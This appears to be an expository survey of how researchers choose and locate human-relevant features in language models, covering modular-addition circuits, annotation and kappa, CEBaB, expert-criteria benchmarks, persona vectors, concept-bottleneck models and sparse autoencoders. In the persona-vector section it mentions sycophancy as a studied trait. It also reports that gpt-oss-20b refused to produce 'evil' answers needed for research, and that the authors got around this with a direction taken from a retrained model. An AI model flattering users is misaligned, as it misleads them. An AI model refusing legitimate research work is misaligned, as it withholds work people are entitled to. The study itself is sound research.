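# How human-relevant features are identified for interpreting language models

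## What a feature is, and why ordinary language does not supply a list of them

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Language models are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer other text. An explanation of a language model's behaviour usually cites properties of the text the model was given. For example, the model might refuse a request because it concerns a weapon, or give a review three stars because it describes slow service. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of a text or situation that a model represents and that an explanation can refer to. A human-relevant feature is one that people can recognise and that matters to the question they are asking about the model.

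Someone has to choose which features an explanation may mention, and researchers disagree about how. Some write a list in advance. Others train a second network to propose candidates, or use the model's own units as they are. Some turn the model's internal numbers into prose without using a list, and others choose features based on the purpose of the explanation.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current models, these lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, so that the numbers at "excellent" can reflect what was excellent. It also has a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their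 output to the incoming list. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the list at any layer as the token's original numbers plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation.

An activation is a list of d numbers, or a point in a space of d dimensions, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. Researchers calculate how far an activation extends along a direction by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the products. They interpret the result as the strength of the feature that the direction represents.

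Neurons are part of the MLP. The MLP multiplies the incoming list by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to each entry (in the original design, one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each entry of the longer list is the output of one neuron. In an intervention, a researcher changes some of these numbers, for instance by setting a neuron to zero or adding a direction to an activation, then runs the rest of the model and observes how the output changes.

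Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a model's neurons don't supply a ready-made list of features, although early work treated them as one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) traces this finding in both brains and artificial networks. The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents many more features than its activations have dimensions. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but if d is in the thousands, it has room for far more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore represent features as directions that overlap slightly, which does little harm if only a few features occur in any one text. Each neuron then helps represent many features and responds to all of them. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues point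 out that neurons can also respond to several features in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### A task that comes with a specification

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. With a modulus of 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 37, because the count returns to 0 at 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task and worked out what it had learned. The inputs are the 12,769 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112, and arithmetic determines the right answer to each. Anyone can test a proposed account of the network by comparing its answers with the network's on every pair.

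The network adds using sines and cosines rather than by carrying digits. It turns a number a into the sine and cosine of w·a, where w is 2πk/113 for a handful of whole numbers k, which places the number on several circles at once. The attention module and MLP combine the values for a and b into the sine and cosine of w(a+b), as if rotating by a and then by b. For each candidate answer c, the output stage computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when c is correct. At a wrong c, the waves for the different frequencies fall out of step and largely cancel. The network relies almost entirely on five frequencies. When the researchers deleted those five, performance fell to chance, and when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies, it improved slightly.

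The task's specification defines the inputs, the outputs and the test. It includes no cosine, and it doesn't determine which variables the network uses between input and output. The published account of those variables has changed more than once.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how it turns one into the other. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues (2024) studied a close relative of the 2023 network, with constant attention and a modulus of 59, and sorted the neurons of each frequency by phase. They found that each neuron acts as one rectangle under a curve. By adding the rectangles, the MLP approximates an integral whose exact value is two-thirds of cos(k(a+b−c)), the wave the output stage needs. This differs from an earlier guess that the neurons multiply using the identity xy = (x+y)²/4 − (x−y)²/4,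 with straight segments standing in for the squares. The rectangle pattern held in another 150 networks.

Researchers also disagree about how many algorithms such networks learn. Zhong and colleagues (2023) reported two, a "clock" that adds the angles of the two numbers and a "pizza" that averages their positions on the circle. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a trained network of each kind from that work and analysed all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to those neurons lay on the same flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation, and the team concluded that the two kinds of network run the same algorithm. In an earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and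 colleagues (2025) described all these networks more abstractly, as carrying out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still treats the pizza algorithm as a separate possibility and tests for it. The test shows that a good fit is weak evidence of which algorithm a network uses. The clock's formulas explain 0.81 of the variance in artificial data built to follow the pizza algorithm, and the pizza's formulas explain the same share in artificial clock data. To rule out the pizza algorithm in its own networks, the study needed further evidence, including a measure of how much the correct answer's score still varies when the difference between the two inputs is held constant.

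The choice of variables can even determine whether a network looks intelligible. Researchers used waves that suit addition to examine networks trained on modular multiplication. They found every frequency in use and suspected a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analyses such a network with waves that suit multiplication and finds that a few frequencies suffice. The network appears to turn multiplication into addition using logarithms. Experts have also disagreed about networks trained on other finite groups. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) notes that one team interpreted such a network using representation theory and a later team reinterpreted it using quotient groups.

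Papers in this area often call modular addition "fully reverse-engineered". That seems fair for the broad use of periodic functions, but it is too strong for the network's own variables, because the account of a single layer changed between 2023 and 2024 and people still argue over whether there is one algorithm or two.

### One restaurant review

Suppose a model reads restaurant reviews and predicts a star rating from one to five. It reads "The soup was excellent but we waited an hour" and predicts three. Here are some features an explanation might use.

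| Features | Explanation of the three stars | Expected effect of swapping the two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the food, quality of the service | Good food raised the rating and slow service lowered it | None |
| Positive words, negative words | "Excellent" raised the rating; no word on the list lowered it | None |
| The contrast marked by "but" | The half after "but" counts for more, and here it is the complaint | The rating goes up |

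All of these are real properties of the sentence, and they lead to different explanations. The second row misses the complaint about the wait, since neither "waited" nor "hour" is a negative word. Only a reader who knows what people want from restaurants would recognize the wait as a complaint. The three-star rating would puzzle someone who works with lists of positive and negative words but be obvious to someone who thinks in terms of food and service.

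Experiments help to a point. If the model gives "We waited an hour but the soup was excellent" four stars, the first two rows need revision. But such an experiment compares only the features that somebody thought to write down. The model might also respond to the price level that soup suggests, the mildness of the complaint, or the length of the review. Nobody can test the explanation on every possible review, as one can with 12,769 pairs of numbers. No arithmetic rule gives the right rating either, since two diners at the same table may give different ratings. The training data has only one rating per review, and many sets of features could predict it about equally well.

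Real reviews make the problem harder because the features often occur together: restaurants with good food often have good service too. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, where they wanted to measure how much training data a model needs for a given task. Tasks in natural language, they write, "are hard to delineate and can confound one another". So they used artificial languages produced by simple probabilistic machines, which let them control how often a given property occurred.

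### What researchers mean by the word

In its most ambitious use, "feature" means a variable of the algorithm that the network runs. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares activations to the memory of a running program. Someone who reverse engineers an unfamiliar program has to divide its memory into variables before working out what each one means. But there may be no single algorithm to recover, or none that people could find and understand. The best candidates for such variables come from toy networks like the ones above, and researchers keep revising even those.

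In practice, researchers usually use "feature" more loosely, to mean a noticeable property of the input that the model represents, where manipulating the representation changes the model's behaviour in a sensible way. Being written in French is one example. In much theoretical work, the question of what counts as a feature doesn't arise, because the theorist supplies the features as inputs to a made-up model and studies how the model stores them.

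Olah tries several definitions of a feature and is happy with none. "A meaningful property that people can put into words" excludes anything a network uses that people do not understand. "Any function of the input" is far too broad, since a detector for "car or cat" then counts as much as a detector for cars, and "mentions soup or contains the word hour" counts as a feature of the review. He prefers to define features as the independent units that a representation breaks down into, and admits that this is fuzzy.

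Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort the usage by what researchers actually point to when they say "feature". They find four kinds of object:

- single neurons
- directions in activation space
- entries in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions
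- nodes in a circuit, meaning a part of the network that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour

In their own, purely geometric definition, a feature is a subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat region in the space of representations. Whether that subspace means anything to people has to be established with separate evidence.

Barez and colleagues build the meaning in. For them a feature belongs to a concept. It is a geometric structure in activation space, its activation must predict the presence of the concept, and it must also have a causal bearing on how the concept shows up in the model's behaviour. A concept, in turn, is a unit of information that one can recognise again in different contexts, and it need not have a name in any human language. (Elsewhere the survey reserves "feature" for representations of concepts that people can interpret, so a nameless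 concept has an uncertain place in the scheme.)

The two definitions differ on whether a randomly chosen direction that tracks nothing anyone can name is a feature. Joshi and colleagues would count it as a feature whose meaning is not yet known, while Barez and colleagues would count it as at most a candidate. The geometric definition is easy to satisfy, so a reader learns little about the model from it until more evidence arrives. A reader learns more from the definition by concepts, but someone must first say what the concept is, which was the hard part in the review.

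In the 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team asks whether even "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or more complex than "dog". The essay also describes a counter in a program's loop, which matters to the computation but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Only someone who understands the program can say what the counter is for. A network may contain similar variables, and a search for recognisable properties of text could easily miss them.

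### Eggs and cubes

A small example shows how several lists of features can fit one network. A model classifies pictures as showing a blue egg, a blue cube, a red egg or a red cube. Researchers study it on twenty pictures and find two numbers that matter at a certain layer. The first is near 1 for blue objects and near −1 for red ones, and the second is near 1 for eggs and near −1 for cubes. Blue eggs are therefore near (1, 1), blue cubes near (1, −1), red eggs near (−1, 1) and red cubes near (−1, −1), which are the corners of a square.

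The natural way to count the layer's features gives two, colour and shape, and both apply to every picture. But we can also draw an arrow from the centre of the square to each corner and count four features, one for each kind of object, with exactly one applying to each picture. The four arrows reproduce the corners as exactly as the two axes do. Real pictures will scatter a little around the corners, perhaps because a furry surface shifts the model towards one answer and a translucent surface towards another. A list of twenty features, one per picture, captures this scatter too. Even if an engineer had set the network's weights by hand with colour and shape in mind, the longer lists would still describe what the layer does on these pictures.

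The lists are useful for different purposes. The two-feature list is best for describing what happens when the first number is pushed from 1 to −1, because one statement covers it, that blue things become red things. With four features, the same fact takes two statements, one for eggs and one for cubes. A green egg, which might land at (0, 1), would be described as "egg, colour unclear" with two features and "half blue egg, half red egg" with four. The four groups are convenient for a tester looking for mistakes, because if the model treats everything within a group alike, the tester can check each group instead of every picture. A list with one entry per case is right when a network has memorised its cases, as it must with the birth dates of celebrities.

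Using an automatic method does not remove the choice. A method that rewards descriptions with few features active at once will tend to produce four features rather than two, and with enough capacity it may move towards twenty. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes the same tendency with three colours and three shapes, where six features would be enough but an oversized dictionary could learn all nine combinations. For the restaurant reviews, the question is whether "good food but slow service" is one feature or two.

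### Fixing a feature and locating it

"Finding a feature" covers two tasks. Fixing the feature means deciding what it is and which texts have it. Locating it means finding where and how the model represents it.

In arithmetic, defining a feature can take one line. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the carry in addition. The carry is 1 when the units digits add up to ten or more, so 17 + 25 has a carry and 30 + 47 does not, and competent people will not disagree about which sums have one. Contestants have to name the place in the model that holds the carry. The organisers then copy the contents of that place from the model's run on 30 + 47 into its run on 17 + 25, and check whether it now answers 32 instead of 42. Much of the literature concentrates on locating features in this way. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*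 (2025) treats proposing variables and searching for them as separate steps, and it uses variables that earlier work had already proposed and verified.

Defining "service" takes longer. Presumably an hour's wait for a table counts and an hour's wait for a late friend does not, but the sentence about the soup could describe either. A researcher must also decide whether to count a waiter who apologised for the delay and brought a free dessert, a cafeteria where customers serve themselves, and a courier who delivered the soup cold. Each decision changes which texts have the feature. A researcher who then trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts these decisions from activations, will be looking for the version of "service" that the decisions define.

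The jobs can come in either order. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* divides the field between researchers who start with a part of the network and ask what role it has, and researchers who start with a concept and look for parts that correspond to it. Those who start with a part still have to define the feature later, by looking at what a neuron or direction responds to and saying what that is. Barez and colleagues remark that calling a feature a "borzoi detector" may reflect a subjective human choice.

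Testing a located feature also depends on having fixed what counts as an instance of the concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) adopts a two-part working test for whether part of a model represents a human concept. The part has to become active when the input contains instances of the concept, and manipulating the part has to change the concept's role in the output. Both halves assume that someone can recognise an instance. Suppose a direction that looks like "service" stays inactive on "we waited an hour". Either the researcher has the wrong direction, or the model does represent service, but with a different boundary from the researcher's. For the carry, only the first explanation is possible, because the definition settles whether adding 17 and 25 involves one.

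## Naming the features first: annotation, task concepts and expert criteria

The most direct way to get a list of features is to write one before looking inside the model. For example, a researcher decides that explanations of restaurant ratings will mention food, service, ambiance and noise, identifies which reviews have each feature, and then examines what the model does with them.

When features are named first, readers already know what the words in the explanation mean. "Bad service lowered the rating by a star" needs no further interpretation, unlike an unnamed direction. Naming a feature also commits the researcher to a prediction that can fail. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, imagine a review that calls a film a "hot mess". An explanation might cite the weather because of the word "hot". If removing the weather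 concept leaves the model's verdict just as negative, the explanation is wrong.

People also tend to ask about models in human terms. An employer might want to know whether a screening model responds to an applicant's gender, and the answer has to be about gender, even if the model doesn't represent it neatly. A list of the units the model itself uses may not include gender.

### Categories from linguistics

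Linguists had defined many features, such as nouns, verbs, subjects and objects, well before neural networks existed. They had also marked them by hand in treebanks, collections of sentences labelled with each word's part of speech and each sentence's grammatical structure. In "The soup was excellent", a treebank marks "soup" as a noun and "the soup" as the subject. Researchers could run thousands of such sentences through a model and train a probe to predict the labels from the activations. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of this work to 2016–2019. It covered syntactic categories, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and sentence length. It found many kinds of information in activations, but finding information there does not show that a model uses it.

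Linguists have argued for decades over the borderline cases of labels such as "noun", and few other lists of features have had that scrutiny. But these labels were made for linguists' questions. Someone who asks why a review got three stars can recognise that "soup" is a noun, but that fact isn't relevant to their question.

### Writing and testing a definition

No existing treebank labels complaints about service, so a researcher who wants that feature has to produce the labels. The researcher first writes a definition, such as "the review reports that the staff, or the way the restaurant organised their work, made the visit worse", and then adds examples and counterexamples. The useful counterexamples are near misses, such as a review that complains about waiting an hour for a late friend, because a review that only discusses soup doesn't help annotators decide borderline cases.

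Two people then label the same reviews without consulting each other. Suppose they label 100:

| | Second annotator: complaint | Second annotator: no complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: complaint | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First annotator: no complaint | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 reviews, but they would have agreed on many by luck. If each had handed out labels at random at their own usual rate, both would have said "complaint" 0.30 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the time and "no complaint" 0.70 × 0.75 = 52.5% of the time, which makes 60% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators filled:

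κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Values between 0.61 and 0.80 count as substantial agreement under a common rule of thumb. Correcting for chance matters most when a feature is rare. If two annotators each find four reviews in 100 that mention an ignored food allergy, and only one review is on both lists, they agree on 94 reviews but kappa is only 0.22.

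The researcher then reads the disagreements. If many of the 15 concern trouble with booking a table, the definition needs a rule about bookings. The annotators then use the revised definition to label a new batch, because they will remember the old one. This may take several rounds.

High agreement shows that people can apply a definition consistently, but the definition may still be poor. Annotators told to mark every review containing the word "waiter" would reach a kappa close to 1 but miss a review about an hour-long wait for a table.

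### Aspects of a restaurant review

In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) labelled food, service, ambiance and noise in restaurant reviews, and also changed them. They started with 2,299 reviews from OpenTable and paid crowdworkers 25 cents per rewrite to change one aspect of a review while keeping everything else the same. For example, a worker might be asked to make the service positive in a review that praised the lobster and the decor but complained of a rude waiter. The rewrites brought the collection to 15,089 texts.

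Five workers marked each aspect of a text as positive, negative or impossible to tell, and five rated the whole text from one to five stars. The team kept a label if at least three of the five workers chose it. Under this rule, "The food was average, but the service was terrible" counts as negative about food, although one worker marked the food as positive and another could not tell. The 254 workers came from a pool the team had used before.

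Fewer than 2% of the aspect labels failed to get three votes, while 12% of the texts had no majority star rating. So people agreed more often about individual aspects, such as the service, than about the overall rating, though a majority is harder to reach with five options than with three. If any version of a review lacked a majority, the team put all its versions in the training data. This keeps the test data unambiguous, but it also removes from it the reviews people disagree about most, which an explanation method might struggle with.

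The rewritten pairs give a direct measure of what an aspect does to a model. For one pair, the effect of service is

effect = model's output for the rewritten review − model's output for the original

On average, changing the food from negative to positive raised the human ratings by 1.84 stars, and changing the service raised them by 0.98. The same changes raised the ratings predicted by a version of BERT, an early language model that the team had trained for this task, by 1.90 and 1.42 stars. The model gives food about the same weight as people do and service about 45% more, a finding that any restaurant customer can understand.

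Abraham and colleagues then tested how well published explanation methods could predict these effects without seeing the rewritten texts. They compared the methods with a very simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and subtracts one model output from the other. The baseline did best overall, and only two of the published methods matched or beat it on any measure. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline used predicted aspect labels for the test reviews and several of the other methods did not. Even so, knowing which reviews had bad service was more useful for predicting the effects than most methods of finding "bad service" inside the model.

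A crowdworker rewriting a review can only guess what the diner would have written if the evening had gone better. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead use an explicit model of how the text is produced. They draw a causal graph of at least eight concepts for each of three tasks. In the graph for job applications, gender affects education and work experience, which in turn affect the applicant's quality. When they change a concept, they recompute everything downstream of it and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same fictional author and outline.

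Changing the reference reversed an earlier result. On the restaurant reviews, asking a language model to edit the text predicted effects better than searching for a similar existing text. On the new data, the best search method correctly judged which of two changes mattered more 74% of the time, compared with 49% for the editing method, about the same as guessing. Toker and colleagues suspect that language models are good at imitating human editors, which helps only when human edits are the reference. The newer reference can't simply be taken as correct either, because its causal graphs are assumptions and its texts are synthetic. The two results show that researchers need to define what it means to change only the service, as well as what "service" means.

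The employer can use the same data to answer their question. GPT-4o's assessments of applicants changed less with race, gender or age than the causal graph implies, perhaps because of training intended to reduce bias.

### Criteria from experts

Crowdworkers don't know which features matter for predicting sepsis or identifying a supernova, so *FIX* and *T-FIX* take their lists of relevant features from specialists in cosmology, psychology and medicine.

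*The FIX Benchmark* (2024) tests whether a method can pick out groups of pixels, words or measurements that experts would recognise as belonging together. Each part of the input receives the average expert score of the groups that contain it, or zero if it is in none, and the benchmark score is the average over all the parts. Suppose an input has four words, and a method puts the first two in a group that scores 0.8, puts the third in a group that scores 0.4, and leaves out the fourth. The benchmark score is (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0) / 4 = 0.5. Repeating the first group would not change this score, but adding a group that contains the fourth word could raise it.

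*T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to prose explanations on seven tasks. An AI research tool drafted a list of criteria for each task from the literature. One criterion for sepsis, for example, is that patients over 65 are more susceptible to rapid deterioration. Ten experts (five in medicine, three in cosmology, two in psychology) then deleted, added and reworded entries, but left about 90% of the draft unchanged. The draft may have been very good, or busy people may tend to accept a fluent list. To find out, someone would have to ask other experts to write lists from scratch.

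To score an explanation, an evaluator model splits it into separate claims, merges repetitions, and gives zero to claims that are unsupported by the patient's data or irrelevant to the prediction. It groups the other claims by criterion and grades each group 1, 0.5 or 0. Each claim gets the highest grade among its groups, and the final score is the average over all the claims. Suppose an explanation cites a temperature of 102°F, a raised heart rate, "abnormal blood pressure" and visible distress. The first two claims fully match a criterion and get 1 each, the third is too vague to get more than 0.5, and the fourth gets 0 because there is no mention of distress in the patient's records. The score is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625.

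Havaldar and colleagues tested six models with four styles of prompt. The best score for labelling emotions was 0.916, but no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.562 on sepsis. Asking the model to reason step by step did not reliably help. Across the tasks, a model's score had no consistent relationship with its accuracy, so accuracy does not appear to show whether a model gives an expert's reasons. To check the pipeline, pairs of machine learning doctoral students trained by the experts reviewed 35 explanations, with moderate to substantial agreement by Cohen's kappa. The experts also reviewed further examples.

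The experts on each task agreed on the criteria, which will not always happen. *T-FIX* allows for this by letting users swap criteria in and out, while *The FIX Benchmark* leaves conflicting opinions to future work. A bigger limitation is that the score compares an explanation only with the experts' list. It therefore measures whether the explanation is relevant to a specialist, but not its faithfulness, meaning how well it matches what the model computes. An explanation could list the textbook signs of sepsis even if the model reached its answer some other way.

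### From a written trait to a direction

Collecting labels by hand is slow. In a newer method called "persona vectors", which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, a language model writes the examples. The method requires only a plain-language description of a character trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Take sycophancy, the habit of flattering the user. A language model turns the description into instructions to be sycophantic and instructions to be the opposite. The model under study answers the same questions under both. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five versions of each instruction and 20 questions, and a second model acts as judge, discarding any answer that scores below 50 out of 100 for showing the intended trait or for coherence. The researcher averages the activations over each set of answers and subtracts:

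v = (mean activation over answers with the trait) − (mean activation over answers without it)

If the first mean is (4, 1) and the second is (1, 2), the direction v is (3, −1). Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. Projecting a new activation onto v indicates how strong the trait is, and adding a positive multiple of v to the model's activations while it writes should produce more of the trait.

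The method makes long lists easy to produce. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used a language model to help list 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost". They had three models answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions, or 1,200 answers per role, then repeated the procedure with 240 traits. In each model, the roles varied most along a dimension running from characters such as bards and ghosts to characters resembling the default assistant. The next few dimensions were harder to name, even though the roles themselves had names from the start, and the team put question marks after some of its own labels.

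*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) takes its 53 traits from the research literature on clinical work, personality, teaching and AI agents. The same six of the 17 clinician traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, were strong by default in both models studied. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the 17 as desirable, including all six. This is encouraging evidence that the written categories correspond to real patterns in the models' behaviour.

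The method can also fail because the model won't write the text it requires. When Zeng and colleagues asked the model gpt-oss-20b for evil answers, it refused, so they had no evil answers to average. The refusal isn't evidence about whether the model represents evil. They did get a working direction by extracting it from a retrained version of the model and transferring it back to the original.

The subtraction picks up everything that differs between the two sets of answers. If the sycophantic answers are also longer and contain more exclamation marks, the direction will include length and punctuation. Models replace the annotators who would have argued over borderline cases, so what counts as "sycophancy" depends on the model that writes the instructions, the model that answers and the model that judges. *PERSONA* (2026) tested several models as instruction writers, and larger ones improved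 the results only slightly. The method therefore doesn't depend on one particular writer, although instructions from two models could produce equally good scores and still differ on which answers count as sycophantic.

### Building the list into the model

All of these methods apply a list of features to a model that was trained without it. The alternative is to train the model to use the list. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts a set of named concepts and then computes its answer from them. A simple one for rating restaurants might start at 3 stars, then add 0.9 times the food score and 0.5 times the service score. Good food (+1) and bad service (−1) would then give 3.4 stars, and the formula would fully explain how the scores become stars.

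Predicting the next word of arbitrary text requires more than concepts such as food and service. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) therefore built a list of 33,732 concepts, called Atlas, and trained Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, around it.

To make the list, a language model wrote short tags for 44 million passages of web text, academic writing, mathematics and code, producing about 14 million different tags. The team grouped these into 80,000 clusters by similarity, discarded roughly 17,000 that a language model judged incoherent, had the model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They then trained a smaller model to apply the concepts to 1.5 trillion tokens of text. These labels are rather loose. A judge model rated how relevant the concepts were to the passages, giving an average of 3.50 out of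 5 for the original passages and 2.94 for new passages labeled by the smaller model. The team counts a rating of 2 or higher as a success, which means the concept is at least minimally present.

Language models wrote the tags and the names, and people only checked them. In a first study, nine annotators saw the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They recognised a concept in 55% of their responses and saw mostly noise in 17%. In a second study, annotators rated how well different names fitted the words, without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names of different concepts with similar labels 2.72. This is good evidence that the names fit, but it covers only 34 concepts, about a thousandth of the library.

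Inside Steerling-8B, a module splits the final activation h into three parts before the model chooses its next tokens:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of directions for a much larger set of unnamed ones, and ε is the remainder. The output stage is linear, so the score for each possible token splits into the same three parts. If "slow" scores 6, the named concepts might contribute 3.5, the unnamed ones 2 and the remainder 0.5. The named part splits further into a contribution from each concept.

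The sum is exact even if the named concepts contribute nothing, because the leftover is defined as the rest. Training therefore has to push the model to use the concepts, which it does by rewarding the model for predicting the concept labels and by randomly dropping parts of the leftover. Across a thousandfold range of training compute, models from larger runs predicted the labels more accurately and relied more on concepts and less on the leftover. But a small leftover doesn't show that the named concepts explain the output, because the unnamed concepts may account for it instead. The part from k alone shows how much the named concepts contribute.

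Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which had between two and 16 times as much training compute. That comparison mixes the effect of the concepts with the effect of less training. In a cleaner test, Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without the concept module, and found that the module made performance slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale. The module takes up 4% of the parameters. The concept list can be used to explain only models trained this way, not existing models trained without the module.

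### What the list leaves out

The main objection to choosing features in advance is that the model may rely on a feature nobody listed, such as the length of the review in the soup example. The explanation will then be incomplete, even though it is readable and its labels may have high kappas.

Defenders can reply that the gap is measurable. Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts and leftover show how much of each output the named concepts don't account for. In a similar check on ordinary models, Lu and colleagues found that the main directions of variation among their roles accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations on everyday conversations. They think the rest probably concerns the content and grammar of the replies. These percentages measure only variation in activations, and a small part of an activation can have a large effect on what the model writes.

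This is a strong reply to the charge that a fixed list must conceal its own gaps, but it is weaker when the missing feature is correlated with a listed one. If long reviews tend to complain about service, the effect of length will be attributed to "service" and the unexplained part will look small. The problem can also occur inside a bottleneck. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The variable's effect on the output is calculated correctly, but the label describes only part of the information it carries. Rewritten pairs like those in *CEBaB* can separate two such features, but only once somebody suspects the second one.

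A large unexplained part also doesn't show which features are missing. To look for them, a researcher can sort the reviews by how badly the four aspects predict the model's rating and read the worst cases. If most of them are very long, the researcher can add length to the list of features. This works as long as the researcher can see what the worst cases have in common.

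## Learning candidate features from the model and naming them afterwards

Many researchers prefer to start with the model's activations rather than a written list of features. They train a second network to find directions that recur in the activations, then work out what each direction means.

The main argument for learning features from the model is coverage. A model trained on a large part of the internet presumably represents far more properties of text than anyone could write down, and some may never occur to a person. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) object in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that methods built on labelled examples of a concept "demand that researchers begin with the answer".

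### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Its encoder turns an activation x into a longer list of numbers f, with one entry for each latent in the dictionary. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of f can be exactly zero. Each d is a direction of length 1 that belongs to one latent, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrix W, the constants b and c, and all the directions, so as to make this loss small on average over a very large number of activations:

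loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the use of latents, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. The penalty reflects a guess that a single sentence involves only a few of the enormous number of concepts found across all the text on the internet. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K largest entries of f.

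In a small example, the activation is (3, 4), the three latents have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and b is zero. The encoder computes −1, −0.5 and 4.9, which ReLU turns into 0, 0 and 4.9. The decoder returns 4.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.94, 3.92). The squared error is 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.01, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.49, so the loss is 0.50. An encoder that gave the first two latents the values 3 and 4, and the third 0, would rebuild the activation perfectly, but its penalty, and therefore its loss, would be 0.70.

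If the first direction stands for good food and the second for slow service, the third stands for "good food but slow service". As with the eggs and cubes, the penalty favours a separate latent for the combination if it is common enough to justify a dictionary entry, whether or not that latent is useful to the person reading the explanation.

The loss contains no labels and no information about what the model later does with the activation. Researchers hope that directions which allow short, accurate descriptions of activations will also be ones that people recognise.

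### The 2023 result and what followed

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic produced the best-known early evidence in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team tried dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents and focused on one with 4,096.

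One latent responded to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. No neuron did anything similar, and the one whose output tracked the latent best responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. An SAE trained on a second model with a different random starting point had a closely matching latent.

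The team chose examples like this one because they are easy to test, so the examples can't show what a typical latent is like. To assess typical latents, a human evaluator scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which, and Anthropic reported in its summary of the work that the latents scored much higher. The team also ran the model with the MLP's activations replaced by the SAE's reconstructions, which kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to predicting the next token.

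Researchers have since trained SAEs on much larger models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the Gemma 2 and 3 families, according to *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They have also trained transcoders, which have the same encoder, decoder and penalty as an SAE but predict an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder's latents therefore describe the layer's computation rather than the activations passing through it. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda inspected 50 random latents of each kind without knowing which kind each was, and saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's latents and 38 of the SAE's.

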